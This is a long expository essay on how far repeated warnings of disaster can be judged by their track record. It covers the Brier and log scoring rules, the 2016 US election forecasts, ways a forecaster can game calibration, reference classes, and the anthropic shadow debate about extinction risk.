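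Alexander argues that a doctor who warns "this might be the dose that does it" has not made a failed prediction if the patient survives. How much the survival counts against the doctor depends on how high the doctor said the risk was. Suppose the doctor gave a warning before each of five doses and put the risk at 5 per cent each time. If the risks are independent, the probability that all five doses are safe is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. If the doctor had put the risk at 50 per cent each time, the probability would be 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Compared with somebody who said there was no danger at all, five safe doses count against the doctor who said 5 per cent by only 1.3 to 1, but against the doctor who said 50 per cent by 32 to 1.

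Failed warnings may not be independent of each other. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a batch of medicine is poisonous and warns five patients before any of them takes it. If the batch is clean, all five warnings fail together, so the chance of five failures is 50 per cent, not the 3 per cent we would get by multiplying the five probabilities. The five failures count as one because they come from the same mistaken belief. Multiplying is correct, though, when the doctor gives the warnings one after another and each probability already takes into account the earlier doses that turned out to be safe.

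In the drug example, the danger also rises as the patient continues. Suppose the doctor is 80 per cent confident that one of ten increasing doses will be the first lethal one, with each dose equally likely to be it, and 20 per cent confident that all ten are safe.

| Safe doses so far | Credence that one of the remaining doses is lethal | Risk of the next dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 8% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
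| 8 | 44% | 22% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 0% | – |

Every safe dose makes it less probable that the patient will reach the lethal one, yet the next dose is more dangerous than the last. The patient can therefore be right that the doctor's general theory looks worse than it did, even though the doctor is also right that the next dose calls for more caution.

It is fair to complain that a forecaster has been "wrong every time" if the warnings were confident or the danger has no reason to grow. Alexander imagines a woman who announces before each election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Nothing makes this more likely at the fifth election than at the first. Suppose she puts the chance at 90 per cent each time, and a listener gives equal credence to her figure and their own, which is almost zero. The listener starts by putting the chance at 45 per cent, and after three elections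 without a dictatorship should put it at about 0.09 per cent.

The listener's estimate falls back to what it would have been if they had never met her. Her raising the alarm is no reason to lower it further. If they had their own reasons to think the chance was 2 per cent per election, three quiet elections would do little to weaken those reasons.

Alexander had three disputes in mind: sending weapons to Ukraine, President Biden's age, and the regulation of AI systems. Some of his readers objected that he had assumed what was in dispute. Everyone agrees that any drug has a lethal dose and that old people eventually die, but the two sides disagree about whether one more shipment of weapons would provoke a nuclear attack, or whether a larger AI model would be dangerous. A person who starts out certain that a danger will arrive one day can explain away any number of failed warnings.

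Others accepted his argument but said that each failure should still count a little against the idea that danger is inevitable. The table supports this, and Alexander agrees that people should update slightly when the warnings were mild. His defenders added that critics often turn "this will be dangerous at some point" into "this is dangerous now" and then refute a prediction that nobody made.

One reader asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. In the table, the doctor does so after the tenth dose, having said beforehand that the scale ended there. With a new technology, people may not even agree on what the scale should measure, whether years, computing power or something else. Someone who warns of danger without saying where the scale ends can always claim that the danger lies further along. Critics can't reasonably demand an exact threshold from someone who doesn't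 know it, but they can ask for a rough range and for the probability that the danger lies beyond it or doesn't exist.

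## What a score and a track record can show

A doctor who gives a warning before every dose builds up a record, as does anyone who repeatedly estimates the probability of disasters. To grade the record, people need a rule for scoring each forecast against its outcome and some idea of how much of the score is luck.

### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score, which takes its name from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If *p* is the forecast probability of an event, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

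Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The logarithmic score, or log loss, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here too 0 is perfect, but there is no worst score. After a good outcome, forecasts of catastrophe score as follows:

| Forecast probability of catastrophe | Brier score | Log loss |
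|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The 90 per cent forecaster scores much worse than the 10 per cent rival on both measures. Their log losses differ by 2.20, the natural logarithm of the earlier likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. The two scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. Raising the forecast from 99 to 99.9 per cent hardly changes the Brier score but adds 2.3 to the log loss. A forecast of 100 per cent gives an infinite log loss, which the forecaster's other forecasts cannot offset, however good they are.

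Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score by reporting their true credence. Some sensible-looking rules, such as the plain distance between *p* and *y*, reward exaggeration. Under that rule, someone with a credence of 0.6 in a catastrophe who says 60 per cent expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If they say 100 per cent, they expect 0.4, which is better.

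With the Brier score, a forecaster whose credence is *q* and who reports *p* expects

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The expected log loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). The slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive above it, so this loss is also lowest at *p* = *q*.

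A forecaster who believes 60 per cent but says 90 per cent to get attention expects their Brier score to worsen from 0.24 to 0.33, but the worse score deters only people who care about it. J. Scott Armstrong, who edited a handbook on forecasting, told Knowledge at Wharton in 2016 that forecasters in business and public policy often use forecasts as a political tool, and that this makes the forecasts worse.

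### Luck and small samples

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe really is 90 per cent. A forecaster who says 90 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.09, and a rival who says 10 per cent has an expected score of 0.73, where lower is better. But one time in ten the catastrophe won't happen, and then the forecaster will score 0.81 and the rival will do better. A forecaster who gives the correct probability should therefore sometimes get a score as bad as 0.81 on a single event.

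A score also depends on how predictable the events were, so anyone can score very well by forecasting sunrises. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that the lowest log loss anyone can achieve in the long run equals the average entropy of the process, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A grader would have to know the entropy beforehand to tell whether a forecaster has done as well as possible. They conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone.

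How many events does a comparison take? Suppose one forecaster says 90 per cent each time and is right about the chance, while a rival says 70. Each catastrophe multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the better forecaster by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and each good outcome divides it by 3. On average, one event adds

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.3) ≈ 0.116

to the logarithm of the ratio. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 26 independent forecasts.

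| Correct chance | Rival's forecast | Forecasts needed on average for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 70% | 26 |
| 90% | 80% | 82 |
| 1% | 10% | 42 |
| 1% | 2% | 960 |

These figures are averages, and luck can change the result. After 26 forecasts, 24 catastrophes would favour the better forecaster by 46 to 1, but 23 would do so by only 12 to 1. The bottom row is discouraging for anyone who studies rare disasters. The difference between 1 and 2 per cent can decide whether a precaution is worth buying, but nobody will see 960 independent chances of a world war. Graders therefore have to rely on forecasts of smaller events and hope that skill at those carries over.

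Revisions to a forecast provide a little more evidence. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) explains that a forecast should be a martingale: today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might give later. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a sound forecast of 90 per cent will ever fall to 10 per cent is at most 1 in 9. A forecaster whose forecasts regularly swing this way is doing something wrong, and this can be seen before any deadline has passed.

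### The 2016 election

The American presidential election of 2016 produced a well-documented quarrel over a single outcome. Forecasters thought Hillary Clinton would probably win, but Donald Trump won, so a Clinton win corresponds to the catastrophe in the running example. On election day, Nate Silver's website FiveThirtyEight gave her a 71 per cent chance, according to Milbank (2016), in *No matter who wins the presidential election, Nate Silver was right*. Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, gave her more than 99 per cent, and most other forecasts were at about 85 per cent, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016). The *Huffington Post* gave her 98 per cent, according to Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*.

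| Forecast for Clinton | Brier score | Log loss | Ratio in favour of 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (FiveThirtyEight) | 0.50 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 85% (typical of other forecasts) | 0.72 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| 98% (*Huffington Post*) | 0.96 | 3.91 | 14.5 |
| 99% (Princeton) | 0.98 | 4.61 | 29 |

The result favoured Silver's forecast over Wang's by at least 29 to 1. Someone who had trusted Wang's forecast over Silver's at 9 to 1 should then have trusted Silver's over Wang's at about 3 to 1. If Clinton had won, the result would have favoured Wang's forecast, but only by 0.99 / 0.71, or 1.4 to 1.

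Silver and Wang disagreed much less about the polls than about how wrong the polls might be. Quanta Magazine reported that both had Clinton about 3 points ahead nationally, and that Silver expected her to win 302 electoral votes and Wang 307. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, described his method two days before the vote. He combined the state polls into one figure, the number of points by which every poll would have to shift to produce a tie, which was then 2.6. To turn that lead into a probability, he also had to estimate the likely error in the polls as a whole. He set it below one point, and called the choice "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly". An error of 1.1 points would have lowered Clinton's chance to 95 per cent. He had to assume an error of 5 points, for which he could see no precedent, to match FiveThirtyEight's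 probability.

FiveThirtyEight allowed for polls that were wrong in the same direction across a whole region. Irizarry (2016), in *Not all forecasters got it wrong*, explains that such shared errors make the chance of upsets in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan together much higher than the product of the three separate chances. If each upset had a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure), all three would happen 0.8 per cent of the time if they were independent, but 20 per cent of the time if one polling error caused them all. FiveThirtyEight (2016) explained afterwards that Clinton's lead in the Electoral College wasn't robust, mainly because she was polling weakly in the Midwest, where the states tended to move together.

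So the result counted heavily against Wang's estimate of polling error and hardly at all against the practice of averaging polls. The day after the vote, Wang wrote that the polls were off "massively", and two days later he promised a serious assessment of where he had gone "additionally wrong". Crane and Martin reject blaming the polls as an excuse. They argue that a data scientist's job is to allow for the ways data can mislead, and they compare the excuse to a physicist blaming an electron.

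On election day, in *Final Projections 2016*, Wang also gave 93 per cent, using the larger polling error. If we grade that figure, the result favours FiveThirtyEight by only 4 to 1. But he had written two days earlier that he wouldn't change his calculation so late because it "would not be kosher", and his site had shown 98 to 99 per cent for some time. It seems fair to grade him on the number he had stood by and credit him for publishing how much it depended on one assumption.

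### Was Silver right?

Before any results were in, the newspaper columnist Milbank joked that Silver would be right whoever won, because he had given Clinton a 71 per cent chance and had also said she was one state away from potentially losing. The joke is fair when aimed at someone who says only "I never ruled it out". It doesn't work against the 71 per cent, because that figure would have scored better than Wang's if Clinton lost and slightly worse if she won.

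Barbara Mellers, a Wharton professor who studies forecasting, had defended Silver in the spring over a different forecast. In September 2015 he had given Trump a 5 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, and by spring Trump was doing far better than that suggested. Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton that only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent can be shown to be wrong. Otherwise, she said, a forecaster who misses is "just on the wrong side of maybe". Her example was prediction markets that gave a 75 per cent chance that the Supreme Court would overturn the Affordable Care Act. When the court upheld the law, people wrote that the markets had got it wrong.

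This is correct as a point about strict falsification, but it leaves out the comparison with other forecasts. Anyone who gave a 25 per cent chance that the court would overturn the law deserved three times as much credit as the markets. In the same article, Armstrong asked the more useful question of how well a forecast does against a different approach.

After the election some of Silver's defenders went further than Mellers. Irizarry wrote that Silver "once again, got it right". Stern (2016), in *The Models Were Telling Us Trump Could Win*, agreed, arguing that the point of election modelling was to convey what could happen and not to produce a probability of winning. But the result did count slightly against Silver's 71 per cent forecast for Clinton. It favoured a forecast of even odds over his by 1.7 to 1, and a forecast that Trump was certain to win by 3.4 to 1. Quanta Magazine remarked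 that the only person to forecast the election correctly was Trump himself. A scoring rule applied to this election alone would have ranked him first, so a single event is a poor basis for choosing a forecaster.

On the morning of the vote, the writer at Quanta Magazine said the results would either validate election models or show that they were an immature science. He called both Silver's and Wang's forecasts outliers and advised readers to discard them. The next day he said that none of the models had been "even remotely in the ballpark", though he admitted that one could kindly call the result compatible with Silver's. That is too harsh on a forecast that gave the winner a 29 per cent chance. The test he set that morning was also a poor one, because a Clinton win would have done very little to validate a forecast of 71 per cent over one of 99.

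Crane and Martin object to judging forecasts by results at all. They want people to assess an analysis before the outcome, by asking whether the data are relevant, the model is sound and the meaning of the prediction is clear. As an example of unclear meaning, they point out that Silver wrote that Clinton would "probably" win when he gave her an 83 to 85 per cent chance, and "most likely" when he gave her only 72. (All of these figures count as "probable" on Kent's scale.) They are right that nobody should wait for an upset before questioning a model. There was already evidence against Wang's confidence, since in 2010 he had predicted that the Republicans would gain 53 seats in the House, plus or minus 2, and they gained 63. But the result should count too, because one forecaster had thought it at least 29 times as probable as another had.

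The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had proposed a better test in *Slate* before the vote. *Ranking the election forecasters* (2016) reports that he wanted every modeller to publish a probability for each possible combination of state results, so that afterwards everyone could see who had given the highest probability to the one that occurred. This ranks the models by likelihood and uses far more information than the name of the winner. According to the post, the results may still not clearly favour one model. If one model gives the actual map 0.8 per cent and another gives it 0.0000005 per cent, the first clearly wins. If the figures are 0.8 and 0.5 per cent, the ratio is only 1.6, and readers will mostly keep their earlier beliefs.

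More elections would help, but they happen only every four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, argue that there are too few presidential elections to tell how good the forecasts are. By the earlier arithmetic, if 71 per cent were right at every election, it would take about 4 elections, or 16 years, to get evidence of 20 to 1 in its favour over a rival who always said 99. Against a rival who always said 85, it would take about 47 elections, or nearly 190 years.

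### Calibration and how to fake it

Irizarry's defence relied on calibration. He wrote that someone who calls ten elections at 70 per cent each should get three wrong, and that if they get all ten right, the 70 per cent was wrong. This is a little too strict, because a forecaster whose 70 per cent forecasts are perfectly calibrated will get three of ten wrong only 27 per cent of the time, and none wrong about 3 per cent of the time.

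A perfect record can overstate a forecaster's skill. In 2012 Nate Silver's favourite won in all fifty states, but Princeton University's centre for information technology policy pointed out that his own probabilities implied an 88 per cent chance of at least one miss. He had been lucky, and admirers who judged his skill by that result were bound to be disappointed later.

Good calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Foster and Vohra give a simple example, in which 1 means rain and the pattern goes on for ever:

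| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.25 |
| Second forecaster | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| Third forecaster | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | no | 0.01 |

The first forecaster knows only that it rains half the time. The third has seen the whole pattern but is slightly too cautious, and fails the calibration test because it never rains on the "10 per cent" days. The third's forecasts are still more useful, and the Brier score ranks them higher because it measures both calibration and how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones.

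In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved something more surprising. A forecaster who knows nothing at all about the weather can be almost certain of becoming well calibrated, whatever the weather does. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version of the method. The forecaster only ever says 25 or 75 per cent, and counts as calibrated if it rains on at most half of the "25 per cent" days and at least half of the "75 per cent" days. They keep two totals:

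- the excess, meaning how many more "25 per cent" days were wet than half of them;
- the shortfall, meaning how many fewer "75 per cent" days were wet than half of them.

If there is no shortfall, the forecaster says 75. If there is no excess, they say 25. If there are both, they choose at random, saying 25 with a probability equal to the shortfall divided by the sum of the shortfall and the excess. With an excess of 2 days and a shortfall of 6, for example, they say 25 with a probability of 6/8.

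The method works because the random choice balances the errors that rain and dry weather could add. Whether or not it rains, the sum of the squares of the two totals grows by at most a quarter a day on average. After 10,000 days, neither total is likely to be much above 50 days, which is half of one per cent of the record. The forecaster has to choose at random because an opponent who controlled the weather and knew the forecast in advance could always make it wrong. A similar method with a finer scale of probabilities can make the calibration as exact as desired.

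A grader can make the test harder by checking calibration separately on, say, even-numbered days or days after rain. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass any list of such checks that a computer could carry out. Sandroni then proved, more generally, that if a test reaches a verdict after a finite time and is very likely to pass somebody who knows the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with almost the same probability. Foster and Vohra explain the idea with a test that has to reach a verdict after a single day, which is much the same position a grader is in after one good outcome. If such a test must almost never fail an expert, it practically has to pass everybody.

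Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison of their records can identify that forecaster within a fixed time. The comparison doesn't help if neither knows them, because both can still produce forecasts that pass a test.

People who warn of catastrophe rarely make thousands of forecasts, so few of them could use Foster and Vohra's method. But they could easily get the same effect by padding their record with safe predictions. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts at 90 per cent. Ninety are safe, such as that a large bank will still exist next year, and all of them come true. The other ten are of disasters, and none happens. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 90 per cent despite being wrong about every disaster. A grader who wants to know how far to trust the next warning should score the disaster forecasts separately,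 even though that leaves a sample of only ten.

### Falsifiable theories from people who know nothing

Perhaps graders could avoid these problems by demanding bolder claims. Popper wanted theories that some observation could contradict, and a charlatan might be afraid to offer such a theory. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) tests this idea with a model in which Alice knows nothing about a subject and can't tell whether Bob does. She pays him a small reward for a theory, but only if it gives some possible observation a probability of zero. Bob pays a large penalty if that observation occurs.

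In the simplest case, someone draws a ball from an urn whose balls may be any of *n* colours, and Bob has to name a colour that won't come up. Even if he knows nothing and expects the worst for any particular colour, Alice's penalty needn't deter him, because he can pick a colour at random. The probability that his colour comes up is then 1 / *n*, whatever is in the urn. With ten colours, a reward of $1 and a penalty of $9, he expects to gain 1 − 9/10, or 10 cents. An honest expert gets into difficulty if all ten colours are in the urn, because Alice's rule requires the expert to call one of those colours impossible.

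More data doesn't solve Alice's problem. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that Bob can choose at random among falsifiable theories in a way that makes his pick almost certain to escape refutation, whatever happens later. He can still expect to profit, however large the penalty. They also show that refutation can be useful under a different contract. A penalty for failing a specially designed statistical test would attract experts and keep out the ignorant, which no contract that rewards confirmed theories can do. A serious practical drawback of such tests, as Foster and Vohra note, is that an ignorant forecaster may go an extremely long time before failing.

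Bob's trick depends on having many things to rule out. A dated forecast of catastrophe has only two outcomes, so if he must rule one out at random, he will be wrong half the time. The trick becomes easy again if he can choose the subject. Someone with a theory of coming collapse can meet a demand for falsifiable predictions by ruling out a few things that were never likely, then say the theory has passed every test. Critics should therefore ask for predictions that differ from those of rival theories.

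### Do the failures of past prophets count?

Critics of a new warning often argue that predictions of doom have nearly always failed, so this one probably will too. They treat past predictions of doom as a reference class, a set of cases judged similar to the new one, and use the share that came true as their estimate of the probability that the new warning is right.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the forecasts of political experts, and Foster and Vohra quote his summary of ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. The pessimists, whom he calls doomsters, gave bleak scenarios, such as the break-up of Canada or Nigeria, an average probability of 70 per cent, and 12 per cent of these came true. If every forecast had been exactly 70 per cent, their average Brier score would have been 0.44, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 per cent.

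This counts against confident pessimists, but Tetlock's optimists did nearly as badly. They gave optimistic scenarios a 65 per cent chance, and only 15 per cent of those scenarios came true. The problem may therefore be less pessimism than a tendency, which both groups showed, to expect dramatic change of any kind too often. A critic who cites only the pessimists' record has chosen the reference class that suits the argument.

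Most lists of failed prophecies are much weaker evidence than Tetlock's, because people compile them after the outcomes are known. A list of famous false alarms leaves out the warnings that came true, which people remember as part of the history of a war or a crash. It may also include statements too vague to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 forecast that predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

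The list should also give the probability attached to each warning. If 100 disasters are each forecast at 5 per cent and five happen, the record is perfectly calibrated, and the other 95 warnings should not be counted as failures. Several warnings about the same disaster share one outcome, so they should count roughly as one. People may have prevented some disasters by acting on the warnings. The list could also never include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

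Even an honestly compiled list of past warnings doesn't settle which of them to compare a new warning with. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 4 of 400 warnings about new technologies came true, and that 3 of those 4 were among the 10 warnings that specialists made about their own field. For a new warning from a specialist, the full 400 suggest a 1 per cent chance of coming true, and the 10 suggest 30 per cent. The 10 are more relevant, but they are so few that the figure would be 40 per cent if just one more of them had come true. Probability theory has no rule for choosing the right class. People can at least choose one before they count, explain what makes the new case similar, and report how much the answer changes under another reasonable choice.

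A probability based on past forecasts is a starting point. If a new warning belongs with Tetlock's bleak scenarios, a reader might begin at 12 per cent, which already takes into account that an expert has raised the alarm. Evidence specific to the case then changes the odds. A measurement ten times as likely with a disaster coming as without one would raise the probability from 12 per cent to about 58. Past failed forecasts are a reason to demand evidence like that before believing a forecast of 70 per cent, but they can't show that the evidence doesn't exist.

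They also do not make precautions foolish. The $1 million precaution described earlier was worth buying at any probability above 2 per cent. Tetlock's doomsters were badly overconfident, but a client who treated their 70 per cent as 12 per cent would still have been right to buy it.

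## Forecasts that only survivors can grade

Some people conclude that survival is no evidence about how great the risk of human extinction was, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of it. Anyone who checks such a forecast after its date has survived, and would have found the same thing whether the risk was 10 per cent or 90. Dynomight describes people who reason this way about nuclear war. They point out that if the war had come, nobody would be here to calculate its probability, and they distrust data that can only move an estimate in one direction.

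If they are right, the 9 to 1 ratio in favour of the 10 per cent forecaster is worthless for the worst catastrophe. They appeal to an observation selection effect, a limit on what people can observe that arises because they must exist to observe anything.

### The anthropic shadow

The best-known mathematical version of the argument comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They were mainly concerned with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces of past events. IEET's *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, a popular statement of the argument, gives the example of an asteroid 20 km across. One could hit the Earth in the future, but we will never find that one hit in the last million years, because we wouldn't be here if it had. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could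 discover for this reason.

Their simplest model covers one stretch of the past. There is a chance *P* of a huge volcanic eruption and, if it comes, a probability *Q* that humanity survives it. Without an eruption, humanity is sure to survive. Given that people exist today, the probability that there was an eruption in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The top line is the probability of an eruption that people survive, and the bottom line is the total probability of survival. Ćirković and colleagues divide the true chance *P* by this figure to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

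η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

In their example, *P* is 0.5 per million years and *Q* is 0.1. Out of 200 such planets, an eruption hits 100 and leaves survivors on 10. People are then living on 110 planets, and 10 of those, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high, so the parameter is 5.5. If eruptions were deadlier and *Q* was 0.01, the parameter would be about 50, and it goes to infinity as *Q* approaches zero. They conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

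They object only to treating a clean record as reassuring. We can still learn about such risks in other ways. Astronomers can look for asteroids directly, and what they know about nearby stars can show that a passing star is unlikely to drag the Earth out of its orbit.

### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. He assumes that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. Their evidence includes their survival, which was more probable if the risk was low.

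His argument goes like this:

1. Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
2. Given long survival, the record probably contains fewer such events than their true rate would suggest, since planets with many eruptions seldom last.
3. These two effects cancel out, so over a long record the observed frequency is a reasonable estimate of the true rate.

In his view, the shadow argument concentrates on step 2 and neglects step 1. An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of being fatal, and people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. Was the chance of an eruption in each period 1/2 or 1/11?

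| What people learn | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The middle row favours the higher chance, as the shadow argument implies, but the first row outweighs it. The total is 72 to 1, the same ratio someone would get by tossing a coin 11 times, seeing one head, and comparing a 1/2 chance of heads with a 1/11 chance.

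Thomas explains the match with a coin and a dog. Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its chance of heads. His dog Gemma sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she never does. Her silence on its own would be evidence that there weren't many heads, but Jacob has already counted them, so he learns nothing more about the coin from it. In the same way, people who have already counted the eruptions learn nothing more about how often they happen by finding out that none was fatal.

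An obvious objection is that Jacob would still have been there if the dog had barked. Thomas therefore imagines Jill, a Martian who can study Earth's history but is in no danger from its volcanoes. She could have discovered a fatal eruption, so no shadow affects her, and she can estimate the rate from the record in the usual way. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything about the volcanoes that she knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no apparent bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so they should give the same estimate.

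Selection does sometimes make an observation useless as evidence. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them had a fatal heart attack before turning 100. This is little or no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose only people who had lived that long. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. In the shadow argument, we are like the centenarians, as if somebody had looked for a planet with survivors and found ours.

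The correction for the shadow can also be fairly small in practice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated how often a cosmic disaster sterilises a region of space. To avoid relying on the Earth's survival, they reasoned from how late the Earth formed, and concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the typical interval between such disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas reasons directly from the Earth's survival and gets 4.5 billion.

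### Two hundred worlds and two bags of marbles

The same reasoning applies to the two forecasters. Imagine 100 worlds where the risk of extinction by some date is 90 per cent and 100 where it is 10 per cent. On average, 10 of the first group and 90 of the second survive. People in all 100 surviving worlds see the same thing, but 90 of those worlds had the lower risk. Someone who knows only that their world survived should therefore be 90 per cent confident that the risk was low, up from 50 per cent. Bayes' theorem gave the same answer for an ordinary catastrophe.

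People in the other 10 worlds will reach the wrong conclusion, but only because they were lucky in a way they couldn't have known. Survivors can also only revise their estimate of the risk downwards. A Martian who saw everyone in a world die would raise the probability that its risk had been high from 50 per cent to 90. No inhabitant will make that revision, but this doesn't give survivors a reason to refuse to make theirs.

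Dynomight makes the point with two bags of marbles. Fluffles holds 9 blue marbles and 1 red, and Snowcone holds 1 blue and 9 red. A player picks a bag at random, looks at one marble and puts it back. The player may then pay $50 to open the bag and collect $10 for each blue marble in it. If the marble was blue, there is a 90 per cent chance that the bag is Fluffles, so the bag is worth 0.9 × $90 + 0.1 × $10 = $82 on average and the player should pay. If the marble was red, the bag is worth only $18 on average.

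Suppose the rules change so that a player who sees a red marble goes home, or dies, without getting an offer. Everyone who gets an offer has then seen a blue marble. They should still pay, because the bag is still worth $82 on average, regardless of what would have happened after a red marble.

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* offers a practical test for anyone who thinks that survival is uninformative. In the example of the 200 worlds, the survivors must face the same danger again, but each population may first move to a world of the other kind. If they all stay, 82 of the 100 populations survive again (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1). If they all move, only 18 do. Someone who had learned nothing from surviving the first time would have no reason to prefer staying.

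### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie gave the most famous example in this debate. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, who all fire and miss. The prisoner could reason that if they had hit, he wouldn't be around to think about it, so there is nothing to explain. Leslie found this reasoning inadequate, and so do most people. If there were ten marksmen and each normally hit nine times out of ten, the chance of them all missing by accident would be 1 in 10 billion. The prisoner should strongly suspect that they meant to miss.

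Sober at first defended the prisoner who sees nothing to explain. He argued that the prisoner has to allow for being able to observe only his own survival. Given that he observes anything, that observation was certain whether or not the marksmen meant to miss, so his likelihood ratio is 1. A bystander could have seen a dead prisoner, so the bystander's ratio is enormous.

Strangely, this means the prisoner and the bystander could agree on every fact about the shooting and still disagree about whether the squad meant to miss. Sober later accepted that the prisoner does have evidence, because he was alive before the shots and could have worked out how likely he was to survive on each hypothesis. Sober still applied his objection to arguments about why the physical constants permit life, since nobody was alive beforehand to work out the odds.

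Most forecasts of catastrophe are like the firing squad in that the people who hear them already exist. Someone told today that there is a 90 per cent chance of extinction by some future year can write down how plausible they find the forecast and what probability of survival it implies, then wait. If they are alive after that date, they have learned something new, and they can update on it without any theory about why they exist.

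The case is different for asteroids that would have stopped humans from evolving, because human existence depended on their absence from the start. Sober's objection could still apply here. Thomas's Martian example is a good argument that it doesn't, since Jack and Jill can also compare what they have observed. But philosophers disagree more about this case because they make different assumptions about self-location, meaning how people should reason about which observer they are.

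### When self-location matters

The 200 worlds included both kinds, so most survivors were bound to be in the safer ones. Suppose instead that all 200 have the same risk and nobody knows whether it is 90 per cent or 10. On average, 20 worlds will survive in the first case and 180 in the second. Somebody is almost certain to survive either way, so knowing that there are survivors somewhere doesn't help tell the two cases apart. Is the survival of *this* world still evidence about which case is true?

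Assume that every world has one population of equal size before the date and, if it survives, another afterwards. An observer who starts out undecided will then reach the following conclusions:

| Assumption | Credence that the risk was 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| My existence was guaranteed as long as it was possible | 50% |
| I am a random member of the people alive after the date | 50% |
| I am a random member of all the people alive before or after it | 84% |
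| I am more likely to exist if there are more people | 90% |
| I should treat this world's survival like any other chance event | 90% |

Survival is uninformative only under the first two assumptions. The first has the drawback, already mentioned, of leaving the survivors no reason to stay where they were. The second is harder to dismiss. Crisford finds that it can produce an anthropic shadow, but only if there are a great many inhabited planets and people compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in history. It isn't clear what "the same point" would mean on another planet. It could be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants learned to talk. Crisford also points out that Bostrom himself, in *Anthropic Bias*, distrusts conclusions that depend heavily on a choice like this.

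The 84 per cent in the third row comes from comparing two fractions. If the risk was high, 20 of the 220 populations lived after the date, and if it was low, 180 of the 380 did. The second fraction is about 5.2 times the first, so survival is evidence for low risk by about 5.2 to 1, rather than 9 to 1. Crisford identifies this reduction with the doomsday argument, which holds that a long future is less likely than it seems because we would then be living unusually early in history.

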